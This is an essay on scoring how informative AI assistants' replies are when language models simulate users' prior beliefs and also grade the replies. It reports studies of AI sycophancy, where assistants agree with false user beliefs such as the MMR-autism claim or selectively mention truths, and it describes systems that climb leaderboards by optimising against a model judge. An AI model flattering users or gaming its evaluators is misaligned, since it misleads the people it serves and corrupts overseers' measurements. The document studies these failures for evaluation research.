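# When One Language Model Simulates Users' Beliefs and Judges How Informative Replies Are

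## What does it mean to score a reply against a simulated user's beliefs?

Evaluators have long graded AI assistants' replies for accuracy and for whether people like them. Some now also assess how informative a reply is to the reader. An accurate reply may repeat what the reader already knew, so the evaluator needs to know what the reader believed beforehand. In much current work, a language model plays the reader to supply those beliefs, and often a language model also grades the reply.

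Suppose a parent has read that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, thinks this is probably true, and asks an assistant whether to delay a child's next dose. In one reply, the assistant agrees that the worry makes sense, adds that plenty of parents share it, and calls waiting a sensible precaution. In another, it explains that the claim is false and comes from a retracted study from the 1990s, and that delay leaves the child vulnerable to measles.

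Such parents are easy to find. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May and found that 66% had heard the MMR claim. For each of the poll's four vaccine myths, at least half answered "probably true" or "probably false". Replies that agree with the user are also easy to find. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave recent models multiple-choice questions along with a user's suggestion that contradicted the model's first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. Half the suggestions were correct, so some of these changes were proper revisions. The rest were sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to go along with what users already think.

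To compare the two replies without recruiting parents, an evaluator assigns three roles to language models. The *assistant* writes the replies. The *simulator* plays the parent and outputs what the parent believes. The *prior* is that belief before the reply, and the *posterior* is the belief after it. The *judge* grades the reply. One model can take several of these roles.

### From a stated belief to a score

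The evaluation starts from the simulated user's prior beliefs, which may be a probability, such as 0.7 that the vaccine causes autism, or a list of what the user does and doesn't know. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a topic into concepts and labels each one as unaware, struggling, partial or well known for a given simulated user.

Next, the assistant answers. It should see only the parent's message, since a real assistant has no access to users' beliefs beyond what they write. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulator a private card describing the user and keeps it from the assistant. It tests 20 assistants on 806 tasks in fields such as health, finance and travel.

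The evaluator then needs a posterior, and methods described in the same terms can obtain it differently. The simulator can read the reply and state its belief again. A model can also forecast the change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the model receives a person's initial rating of a statement from 0 to 100 and the whole conversation, then predicts the later rating as a single number. Alternatively, a model can weigh only the new evidence, and the evaluator can combine the result with the prior using Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief.

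These routes can give very different results. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a test in which a model with a strong prior read 25 facts in favour of a hypothesis and 25 against it. The model then stated a belief of 0.51, as if it had never had a prior, while the explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. People tend to cling too strongly to their prior beliefs, so a simulator that restates its belief after reading may change it far more than a person would.

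Some evaluators skip the posterior and have a judge grade the reply against the prior. Both methods then average the scores over many simulated users. This average can hide differences between users. The correction above is new to the parent but not to a paediatrician, and an assistant that serves only one of them well can get the same average score as one that serves both passably.

### Three measures

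*Informativeness* is how much a reply improves or changes what a particular user believes. Improving a belief is different from changing it, and existing measures vary in which they track.

A *belief-shift score* is the distance between prior and posterior. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) gives the standard name for the result, Bayesian surprise. For a yes/no belief that moves from probability p to probability q, it is, in bits,

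D(q ‖ p) = q · log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) · log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

The measure is zero when the user's belief does not change. It can grow without limit when the user becomes sure of something they had considered almost impossible. If the correcting reply lowers a parent's belief from 0.7 to 0.2, the change is 0.77 bits.

*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), for example, scores questions by how much their answers shift a running belief about a hidden object. One language model asks the questions to identify the object, and another that knows what it is answers them. The game has no list of candidate objects, so the belief consists of weights on concepts such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". After each answer, a third model, the Interpreter, names up to five concepts and rates how strongly the answer supports each, from −1 to 1. The update multiplies each concept's weight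 by e raised to its rating, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the first question is what the object is made of, and the answer is that it is shiny and metallic. If the Interpreter rates metal 0.9, steel 0.7 and aluminium 0.6, these concepts hold 39%, 32% and 29% of the belief before any pruning of weak concepts. The question's score is the divergence between the new weights and the old ones.

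Hutson and colleagues ran the game on 858 objects. Games were 43% shorter when this score was one standard deviation higher. In 160 games played by four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, average score and game length were also closely related, with rank correlations of −0.95 and −0.90. These results are strong because the Interpreter has no influence on how long a game lasts.

Without that outside check, the score would have been much harder to trust. Hutson and colleagues tuned its settings on 40 games, and the results depended heavily on the threshold for discarding weak concepts. The correlation with game length was −0.78 at a threshold of 35% but +0.45 at 65%, which would rank the questions backwards. The formula also gives any concept absent from the old belief a weight of 10⁻¹², so a new concept that takes a tenth of the belief adds about 3.7 bits by itself. Much of the score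 therefore probably reflects how many new concepts the Interpreter lists. Hutson and colleagues acknowledge that the belief update is misleading if the Interpreter misreads an answer.

For a *judged novelty score*, a judge sees the user's stated prior and the reply, and rates how much of the reply is new to that user, without using a posterior. For the parent, a judge might give 0.2 to the agreeing reply and 0.8 to the correcting one. *CollabSciReM* (Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer, 2026) uses a looser version to train research assistants, in which a model rates each turn of a conversation from 0 to 1 for novelty relative to the user's needs, alongside ratings for justification and logical flow. Such a rating is easy to obtain and can cover a whole page of prose that no single probability would capture. Its weakness is that "new to this user" is defined only by the judge's reading of the prior.

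A *tested gain* is the rise in correct answers to a fixed set of questions. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) takes the plain difference between the share correct after reading and the share correct before. The more common form divides by the room left for improvement:

g = (post − pre) / (1 − pre).

The physics educator Richard Hake popularised this normalised gain as a way to compare classes that start from different levels. In *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, he gives the example of a class that averages 44% before teaching and 63% after, gaining 19 of a possible 56 points, so g is 0.34. Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to people who discuss mathematics problems with an assistant, testing them before and after. If the parent answers four of ten questions on measles and vaccines correctly before the correcting reply and seven after, g is 0.5. If the agreeing reply lowers the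 parent's score from four to three, g is about −0.17.

Because of the division, equal losses can get very different scores. Someone who falls from 90% to 80% scores −1, while someone who falls from 10% to 0% scores −0.11. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), which uses the measure to study AI peers meant to help students overcome physics misconceptions, points out that it cannot be computed for a student who scores perfectly on both tests. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) adds that it is biased with respect to pre-test scores, enough to change conclusions about which groups of students learned more. Averages over a class are safer than scores for single users. Despite these problems, tested gain is the only measure here with a built-in answer key.

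### Movement is not learning

The formula measures how far a belief moves but not whether it moves toward the truth. Suppose the agreeing reply raises the parent's belief in the false claim from 0.7 to 0.9, which scores 0.17 bits. Suppose the correcting reply lowers a wary parent's belief only from 0.7 to 0.5, which scores 0.13 bits. An evaluator who ranks assistants by belief shift would rank the one that agreed with the false claim higher.

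Anyone who knows that the claim is false can restore the score's sign by measuring how each reply changes the probability the parent gives to the truth. The agreeing reply lowers that probability from 0.3 to 0.1, a loss of 1.58 bits on a logarithmic scale. The correction raises it from 0.3 to 0.5, a gain of 0.74 bits. But this requires an answer key, and belief-shift scores are appealing largely because they don't need one.

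Scoring replies by how far they shift users' beliefs can still make sense. If users' priors are well calibrated, they weigh evidence correctly, and the evidence comes honestly from the world, then the average belief shift equals the average gain in the log-probability of the truth. Flattery violates the condition about honest evidence, and Batista and Griffiths (2026) work out the consequences in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

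They consider a person who has seen some data, forms a hunch and shares it with a chatbot, which replies with another piece of data. An impartial chatbot draws that data from the world, and with enough of it a rational person settles on the hypothesis that best fits the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from what the hunch predicts, but the person treats them as independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hunches people might voice and the examples they might get back, the expected belief after the exchange equals the belief before it. This is because the overall probability of an example, summed over hunches, is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. On average, users get no closer to the truth, but each sees repeated confirmation and becomes more certain.

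When this happens to a hundred parents who all start at 0.7, about seventy voice the false claim and thirty voice its denial. After enough confirmation, each is nearly sure of whatever they voiced. The average belief is still 0.7, but the average belief shift is 0.88 bits, about five times the score of the single flattering reply.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's rule-discovery task. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The chatbot's instructions differed across five groups.

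| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Change in confidence, round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Enthusiastic agreement, no instruction on sequences | 11.8% | not given here |
| Sequences that confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the unmodified chatbot became more confident, and they found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences. The unmodified chatbot and the one told to confirm did not differ significantly on either measure. These results call for caution because the comparison with random sequences was exploratory, more people in the random-sequence group left without giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group), and the number puzzle had no stakes. Each rating also applied to whatever rule the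 person held in that round, so the ratings do not track one fixed belief.

The table shows a problem with simply reversing the belief-shift score so that a larger fall in confidence counts as more informative. The group that learned most did have the largest shift, a fall of 57 points, yet about 70% of that group never found the rule. They had presumably learned that their guess was wrong, which is worth something, but a change in confidence cannot distinguish that from confusion.

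Checking replies for false statements is not enough either. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a rational user who starts out 50% confident that, for example, vaccines are safe, and talks with a chatbot for 100 rounds. When the chatbot always flatters and may invent evidence, half of the simulated users become 99% confident in the false answer at some point. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowers that rate. But a chatbot that never states a falsehood and flatters in only one reply out of ten still misleads more users than an impartial one, because it can choose which truths to mention.

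Agreeable replies can still be informative. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 tasks, from forecasting the stock market to sharing money, with or without an AI chat. The baseline AI was sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's initial leaning. Even so, the chats drew people with opposite leanings together by 0.22 standard deviations and raised accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12. Prompting the AI to be more flattering weakened the convergence but did not push people further apart than no chat at all. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, which fits their data. A judge that penalised replies for an agreeable tone would therefore sometimes penalise informative ones.

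### Why models do the work

Asking people is the obvious remedy, but Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, describe human studies as "costly, time-consuming, and hard to reproduce", and the scale of current evaluations supports this. Lee and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour to collect 705 conversations. Deng and colleagues run each of their 806 tasks with several kinds of user for every one of 20 assistants, and would have to start again with each new release. Gaddipati and colleagues give similar reasons for using a model as the grader, saying that it is consistent across large datasets and costs far less than experts.

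A better reason to use a simulator is that it can start from the same prior for each reply, so the evaluator can test two replies on exactly the same user. A real parent who has read the correcting reply can't forget it before reading the agreeing one.

It is also convenient to use one developer's models for several roles. For their training data, Gaddipati and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write both sides of the conversations and GPT-5-mini score them. They used a model from another developer, DeepSeek, for the final comparison, so that the evaluation would not simply reward the scoring model's own preferences. Without that step, a model's mistake about what users believe can carry over into its grade for the reply.

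Suppose a language model simulates a user's beliefs, and the same model or a closely related one grades the reply. Does the score measure anything a real person would learn? If it does so only partly, how much of the shortfall can a second model or data from real people correct?

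## When does using one model for both jobs make the score circular?

An informativeness score depends on what the reader believed before reading the reply, and in these evaluations a model guesses that prior belief. Only the judge, which reads the guess alongside the reply, can catch a wrong one, because no real reader is present and the assistant never sees the guess. If the same model is both simulator and judge, it probably makes the same mistakes about what people believe in both roles. When that happens, the simulator produces a wrong prior, the judge treats it as plausible, and the evaluator gets a wrong score with no sign of the error.

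Such a score is circular because the evaluator has checked it only against the assumptions that produced it. The lack of an outside check matters more than the number of models. Asking a hundred real parents about their beliefs would reveal the mistake even if one model did everything else, but adding a second model with the same wrong picture of parents would not. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a model that misjudges people when it simulates them will probably repeat the error when it grades, since it might notice the error at that point.

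### A wrong prior can reverse a ranking

The parent who is worried about the MMR vaccine could get either of two replies. Reply A explains that the journal retracted the study behind the autism claim, and Reply B explains that measles is highly contagious. Both statements are true. Each reply offers evidence that is nine times as probable if its statement is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 9 (an invented number). By Bayes' rule, each reply multiplies by 9 the reader's odds that its statement is true.

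Suppose real parents give the retraction a probability of 0.30. Their odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, and reply A raises them to 3.86, a probability of 0.79. The belief-shift score is 0.75 bits. But the model's training text is full of references to the retraction, so it simulates parents who already give it a probability of 0.80, and for them the same reply scores only 0.20 bits. The model scores reply B too high, because it plays a vaccine-hesitant parent as someone who doubts that measles spreads easily, which nearly all real parents know.

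| Invented example | Belief before | Belief after | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A, real parents | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Reply A, simulated parents | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Reply B, real parents | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Reply B, simulated parents | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Reply A teaches real parents far more, yet the evaluation ranks reply B first. If asked how much of each reply is new to this parent, a judge that shares the simulated priors would also rate A low and B high. The evaluator might then take the agreement between the judge's ratings and the belief-shift scores as confirmation. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against that inference, because models can agree either through independent reasoning or through habits inherited from shared training.

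The ranking of the two replies still flips between real and simulated parents even if we know that both statements are true and measure how much each reply raises the log-probability of the truth. Reply A raises it by 1.40 bits for real parents and 0.28 for simulated ones, while reply B raises it by 0.13 and 1.10.

The simulated priors in this example have large errors of 50 percentage points. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries. The models' estimates of the share of people who would choose a given answer were off by about 20 points on average. This is only a rough guide here, because a population share is not one person's probability. With 20-point errors in the same directions as in the example, reply A would still score higher, but its lead would shrink from 0.66 bits to 0.23. Errors of that size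 would still reverse the ranking of closer pairs. If people give two claims probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 and the model simulates 0.7 and 0.5, the two scores swap.

When two replies argue for the same claim, the stronger argument gets the higher score whatever the prior, because both start from the same belief and push it the same way. When replies argue opposite sides, as when one flatters the parent and the other corrects them, the ranking can depend on the prior. Suppose one reply multiplies the odds of a claim by 9 and the other divides them by 9. At a prior of 0.3, the supporting reply scores 0.75 bits and the opposing one 0.30. At a prior of 0.8, they score 0.20 and 0.82.

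### Being consistent and being right

Any check that stays inside the model can find only inconsistency. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) credits the statistician Dawid with observing in 1982 that "a forecaster assessed under its own predictive law finds nothing to correct". In the example, an evaluator could generate a thousand simulated parents, ask each about the retraction, and compare the average answer with the stated prior. Both would be close to 0.80, even though real parents would still be at 0.30.

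More refined tests have the same limit. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's prior predicts which way its belief will move. A rational believer's prior can't predict this, because any predictable change should already be part of it. The test is useful for checking whether a simulator updates sensibly, but a simulator that started every parent at 0.80 and then applied Bayes' rule perfectly would pass, whatever those parents actually believed. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) rightly treats coherence as a prerequisite for reading a model's outputs as posteriors, since coherence is necessary for that reading but not sufficient.

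Zerhoudi's experiment shows that comparing models with one another cannot reveal an error they all share. Zerhoudi used human answers from seven of the countries to estimate the models' average error on each question, then subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The mean error fell by a third, from 0.194 to 0.129. Disagreement among the six models stayed the same, because subtracting the same number from every estimate does not change the gaps between them.

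Only some of these errors cancel when an evaluator compares two assistants. In Zerhoudi's data, 58% of the variance in error was common to all six models, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country, so it cancelled when one country's estimate was subtracted from another's. The rest remained, and the average error fell only from 0.199 for single estimates to 0.166 for differences. The errors don't cancel for replies A and B because the model overestimates one belief and underestimates the other.

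### Why the prior and posterior need one believer

Using different models for the prior and the posterior is worse than using the same model for both. Suppose model X estimates a user's belief in a claim at 0.3. The assistant sends an empty reply, and model Y then estimates the belief at 0.5. Although the user has received no information, the belief-shift score is 0.13 bits, which reflects only the disagreement between X and Y about people. The correction that moved a wary parent from 0.7 to 0.5 received the same score.

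A change in belief has to be measured within the same believer, which is a good reason for one model to supply both the before and after numbers. Telling a second model what the first one estimated may not be an adequate substitute. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave a model an earlier estimate of the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours, and asked it for a new one. With the patient data held fixed, raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by only 26 percentage points. If the model had fully adopted the earlier estimate and had nothing new to learn, the new one would have risen by 80 points. This suggests that a model mixes a supplied belief with its own, but it doesn't measure how well a model takes on a user's prior, because the patient data justified part of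 the smaller change.

A simulated user can also start with the right belief and still update it wrongly. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) started each simulated participant with a real participant's opinion. On universal basic income, the participants simulated by Gemini-3-Flash-Preview lowered their support by 0.54 points when the thesis they saw was in favour and by 0.05 when it was against. The real participants' opinions moved by similar amounts under both wordings.

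Any evaluator can check for the mixed-model problem by scoring a reply that contains no relevant information, which should score zero. A passage of ordinary length on another subject is a better test than a blank reply, because it also shows whether the score changes just because there is text. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), which studies how models learn from coin tosses, uses a short description of a town library as its placebo.

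*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) states the rule behind the control, which is that irrelevant evidence should not change the probability of a hypothesis. Older models broke this rule when given a passage that belonged to a different science question. GPT-3.5's average confidence in its answers fell from 0.851 to 0.714, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.925 to 0.861. A shift as large as GPT-3.5's in a single belief would score 0.09 bits.

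Asking a model the same question twice can be enough to change its answer probabilities. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Giving the model a few of its own independently drawn answers at the start largely removed the drift. Belief-shift scores are never negative, so random changes in either direction raise them instead of averaging out. An evaluator should therefore run the control on many simulated users and use the result as the baseline for real scores.

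Passing is only weak evidence that a simulator works, however. Zeng and Zhang's model passed, since neutral evidence did not change its estimates and redundant evidence moved them by 0.74 points on average. Yet when the model was given its own previous estimate, its next prediction got worse in 46% of cases and better in only 30%. A simulator can also pass because its estimates are stuck. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that supporting evidence cannot raise a prior that the model already reports as 100%. It therefore helps to add a reply with strong evidence and check that it scores well above zero.

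Most importantly, the control can't detect a wrong prior. The simulated parent assigns the retraction a probability of 0.80 both before and after reading about a library. The score is correctly zero, but replies A and B are still ranked in the wrong order. One model should supply both the prior and the posterior, but that is no reason to rely on the same model to check whether the prior is accurate.

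The risk is smaller when the simulator has less to guess. In one condition of *BayesBench* (2026), "a second instance of the same model" plays a user who asks a chatbot whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The simulator gets a written list of facts and instructions to use only those. The model's assumptions about people can still affect how the user tells the story, but the facts come from the list.

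### What an answer key takes out of the loop

The three measures depend on the model to different degrees. In two of them, a fixed rule or an answer key can replace the model for some steps.

| Measure | What the model supplies | What a rule or key can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-shift score | The prior, and either the posterior or the strength of the evidence | The update, through Bayes' rule, and the sign, if the truth is known |
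| Judged novelty score | The prior and the rating | Nothing in the rating |
| Tested gain | The simulated reader's answers before and after | The marking, and the questions if people write them |

For belief shift, a formula guarantees that the posterior follows from the prior, so an error in the prior carries over into the posterior, as in the worked example. The evaluator's choices also affect the result. *AutoDiscovery* includes an adjustable weight for how strongly new evidence counts, and the size of every shift depends partly on that weight.

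Judged novelty is the measure most at risk of circularity. The judge has to decide what the stated prior implies, what the reply contains and how much the two overlap, and nobody can look up the right answer to any of these questions. For example, a list of true facts about measles doesn't show which of them this parent has already heard.

Tested gain is the easiest measure to protect from circularity. If the questions are multiple choice, a few lines of code can mark them without a judge. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* describes this kind of exact-match grading, which compares an answer with the key after ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. But if the simulator takes the test, the starting score still depends on how it simulates the parent's knowledge. If the simulated parent already knows the answers that a real parent would learn from the reply, the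 test will show no gain.

Open-ended answers require a judge again, and the judge may not follow the key it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade strictly by the key. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the altered key. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, but that of Qwen-3-30B, which is also newer than GPT-4o, fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. This problem would seldom show with a correct key. It would matter most where the key and the model's beliefs differ, for instance on facts that have recently changed.

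A key also needs an independent source. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of ways model-based evaluation goes wrong, calls a key that a model can guess a "predictable secret". If a model can predict which ten questions a measles test will include, an assistant built on that model can cover those ten points and score well, whether or not they are what parents need to learn.

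### "Usually fine"

Many engineers use the same model for more than one job and see no problem with it. Hamel Husain, who has taught evaluation with Shreya Shankar to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, writes on his website in *Can I use the same model* (2025) that this is "usually fine because the judge is doing a different task". He accepts that models can be biased towards their own outputs, but argues that what matters is how well the judge agrees with people.

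His longer guide, *AI Evals*, explains how to establish that agreement. The judge answers one pass-or-fail question, such as whether a customer-service assistant handed the conversation to a human when it should have. An expert labels 100 to 200 examples, and the evaluator keeps some of them aside for a final test. The evaluator then measures the share of real failures the judge catches and the share of good outputs it passes. Husain suggests trying another model only if these results are poor.

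Other sources are more cautious about using one model for both jobs. A comment in the sample code of Anthropic's *強力な実証的評価を作成する*, a Japanese guide to building evaluations, calls it "generally best practice" to grade with a different model from the one that wrote the output. The code then uses Claude Opus 4 to write and Claude Sonnet 4 to grade, so the grading would not catch a mistake common to the whole model family. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes much further, arguing that a model's verdict on model output is circular by construction and that calibrating the evaluator cannot fix this. That claim is too strong, because if a judge's verdicts match people's verdicts on examples it has never seen, the match is evidence in the judge's favour that did not come from any model.

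So Husain is right about the cases he describes. An expert can read a transcript and see whether the assistant handed over the conversation. But informativeness depends on what the user believed beforehand, which the transcript doesn't show.

Suppose an evaluator follows Husain's procedure exactly. Experts read 200 replies, each with a card listing the simulated parent's beliefs, and mark whether the reply gave that parent much new information. They mark "no" for reply A because the card puts belief in the retraction at 0.80, and the judge also marks "no". Both of Husain's rates could reach 100% while the ranking stayed backwards, because the labels would show that the judge reads the card correctly without testing whether the card is accurate. That test requires labels from actual readers, recording either what they believed before the reply or which questions they could answer after it.

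The point about different tasks is also weaker here. Writing a reply about a refund and checking whether it followed the refund policy are fairly separate skills, but stating what a parent believes and deciding what would be news to that parent draw on the same knowledge. A model that lacks that knowledge will tend to fail at both.

### Real gains and a spoiled leaderboard

Even when a model's scores really agree with people's judgments, that agreement can weaken over time. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, have shown how. The field now uses language models to grade whether a passage is relevant to a query, and ranks search systems on leaderboards by those grades. A search system can also use the same kind of model to move the best passages to the top of its results.

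Dietz and colleagues demonstrated the result with 60 systems from a 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of shared search evaluations. As the judge, they used UMBRELA, an open-source tool that has a language model grade relevance. On the systems as submitted, UMBRELA's scores and human assessors' scores differed on which of two systems was better in only 8% of pairs. Dietz and colleagues then used UMBRELA's grades to reorder every system's results, which improved the results according to human assessors. But when UMBRELA scored the reordered systems, its scores differed from the human scores on 18% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human assessors.

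| UMBRELA against human assessors | Systems as submitted | Reordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between leaderboards (Kendall's τ, where 1 is identical) | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems ranked differently | 8% | 18% |

Agreement fell to 0.44 among the top 20 reordered systems, where a leaderboard matters most. The demonstration is an extreme case, because the same grades both reordered the results and scored them. A real system with a similar judge inside would gain less of an unfair advantage. But one submitted system contained such a judge, and it scored 0.81 when graded by UMBRELA and 0.63 when graded by people.

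UMBRELA would have passed Husain's test on the original systems, but its agreement with people fell when the systems changed, even though the judge stayed the same. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes the process as a spiral. A judge agrees with people, so developers trust it and build it into their systems, which really do improve. Leaderboard rank then depends increasingly on access to the judge's signal, and a worse system can rank first. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the first 20 returned by BM25, a classic keyword method, which would give BM25 a perfect score.

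Dietz lists training an assistant against simulated users as one use. A developer who rewarded an assistant for the simulated scores in the worked example would get more replies like B, which tell parents what they already know. Some of the training would probably also help real readers, as UMBRELA's reordering did, because a simulator is rarely wrong about people in every respect. But the score would rise faster than the benefit to readers, and a judge from the same model could not detect the difference.

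Using a different judge, or several, offers limited protection. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that a developer can also build any evaluator's safeguard into the system. A developer can train a system against a panel of judges, and judges from different developers still share much of their training text. Fresh human judgement is the exception because developers can't build it into the system in advance. Old human labels don't offer this protection because they can leak into training data. Husain's position is closer to this than it first appears, because his guide warns that model judges need weekly maintenance.

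Dietz and colleagues describe how two companies handle this in practice. Valence, which sells AI coaching for workplaces, tests its product on simulated users and found that a model judge overstated how effective the coaching was. It now uses separate models to write and to score, and calibrates the scores against human labels. Canva, the design-software company, had a model invent both a document and the query of someone trying to find it again, so that each search had exactly one right answer before the test began. Although a model made up all the data for this first stage of the evaluation, it did not score the results, and no language model worked inside the search system. Canva then tested promising changes on real users before adopting them.

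## Can a model set aside what it knows when it stands in for a user?

A model that plays the parent worried about the MMR vaccine was trained on text about the retraction, the later studies and years of argument over both. To state the parent's prior, it has to answer as though it had seen almost none of that text. Models do this badly in several ways. They use knowledge the user lacks, answer where a person would say "I do not know", make different users too alike, and infer too much about a person's beliefs from a short description. Some of these errors raise an informativeness score and others lower it, so an evaluator can't correct for them by adding a fixed amount.

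### Knowledge that shows through

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated schoolchildren with 2,359 real pupils aged 8 to 11 in Norway who had answered questions about short texts. The prompt told the models to act as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and warned that the student might not always answer correctly. Real pupils got 69% of the questions right. Six models got between 95.6% and 98.5%, and random guessing reproduced the spread of the children's scores better than any of them. The models were given the texts, so this tests reading skill more than prior knowledge, but it still shows that instructing a model to be less able has little effect.

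When a simulated user knows too much, the effect on tested gain depends on the formula. A simulated parent who answers nine of ten questions correctly before reading can have a raw gain of at most 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the real parent, who went from four correct answers to seven. Normalised gain can err in the other direction. If the simulated parent answers all ten correctly after reading, the normalised gain is the maximum of 1, compared with 0.5 for the real parent. Too much knowledge usually makes belief-shift scores for true claims too low, as it did for the reply about the retraction.

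The obvious fix is to tell the simulator what the user doesn't know. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* by pairing obscure real things with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". The prompt told each simulated person that they had never heard of the item. In 192 questions about real items, none of the simulated people claimed to know one, but their ratings did not fully follow this instruction. On a seven-point scale, they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented counterparts, and the gap appeared in all five models.

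The leak is small compared with the effect of full knowledge, since simulated experts rated good and bad items at least 2.8 points apart. Some of the leak may come from how the names sound, and the experiment had no comparison group of real people who lacked the knowledge. But it does show that an evaluator can't confirm a prior by asking the simulator what the user knows, because the simulator can answer correctly while knowledge the user lacks still affects everything else it does.

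What a model knows can also affect how its simulated user responds to a reply. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had GPT-6 Luna write the user's next message in 1,777 real conversations where a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while simulated users objected after 27.1% of each. The simulated users' objections depended instead on whether the chatbot was right. When it endorsed a claim that a model judged incorrect, they objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, the real user kept arguing that nothing ever falls into a black hole, while the simulated user explained why that argument fails.

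A simulated parent who behaved like this would probably make flattery look less harmful than it is. When the assistant agrees that the vaccine causes autism, the simulated parent disputes it, so the false belief rises less than a real parent's would. Telling the model to use only what the user had shown helped somewhat, narrowing the gap in objection rates between wrong and right replies from 41 percentage points to 31. The choice of model mattered too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to being challenged or endorsed much as real users did, but they objected far more often overall and also objected more when the assistant was wrong.

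The correctness labels came from a model in the same family as Luna, and this could have exaggerated the result. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the challenges, Luna's objection rate still doubled, from 25% when the chatbot was right to 50% when it was wrong. But by those labels, real users' objection rate also roughly doubled, from 14% to 27%. The finding is most reliable for endorsements, where a simulated user contradicts its own stated belief.

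### A simulated reader that can say "I do not know"

People often have no answer, and a simulator that always gives one misrepresents what they knew before reading. A blind guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so guessing raises the score before reading and shrinks the gain. Similarly, if a reader has no opinion and starts at 0.5, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves their belief to 0.8 and scores 0.28 bits. If the simulator gives that reader a confident starting belief of 0.9, the same evidence scores 0.06 bits.

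*KnowledgeGain* describes a simulated reader designed around this problem and provides human data for testing it. Thirty science and engineering undergraduates took tests on 30 research topics. Each topic came in three forms: a paper's abstract, an article from the news site ScienceAlert, and a post or thread on X. Every student read ten topics in each form, and the researchers rotated the forms between three groups. A model wrote six questions per topic from the abstract, and the researchers checked them. Each question included "I do not know" as an answer.

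The students answered about 21% of the questions correctly at first. News articles raised their scores by 58.6 percentage points, abstracts by 54.0 and posts by 26.7. The difference between articles and abstracts was not statistically significant, and abstracts took an average of 92 seconds to read, compared with 168 for articles. Posts did worst partly because the questions came from the abstracts, and a short post can't cover everything in an abstract.

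The simulated reader works through the same test in steps:

- It takes on one of five personas drawn from the students' answer patterns. Eight in 30 are "heavy abstainers", for example, and four in 30 are "overconfident misreaders".
- It answers the questions from the persona's background knowledge, with "I do not know" available.
- After reading an article or abstract, it writes two short versions of what the reader might remember and gives each a probability. The program picks one, and the simulator answers again from that memory without seeing the text.
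- For each question it states a probability for every option instead of choosing one, and the program draws an answer at random from those probabilities.

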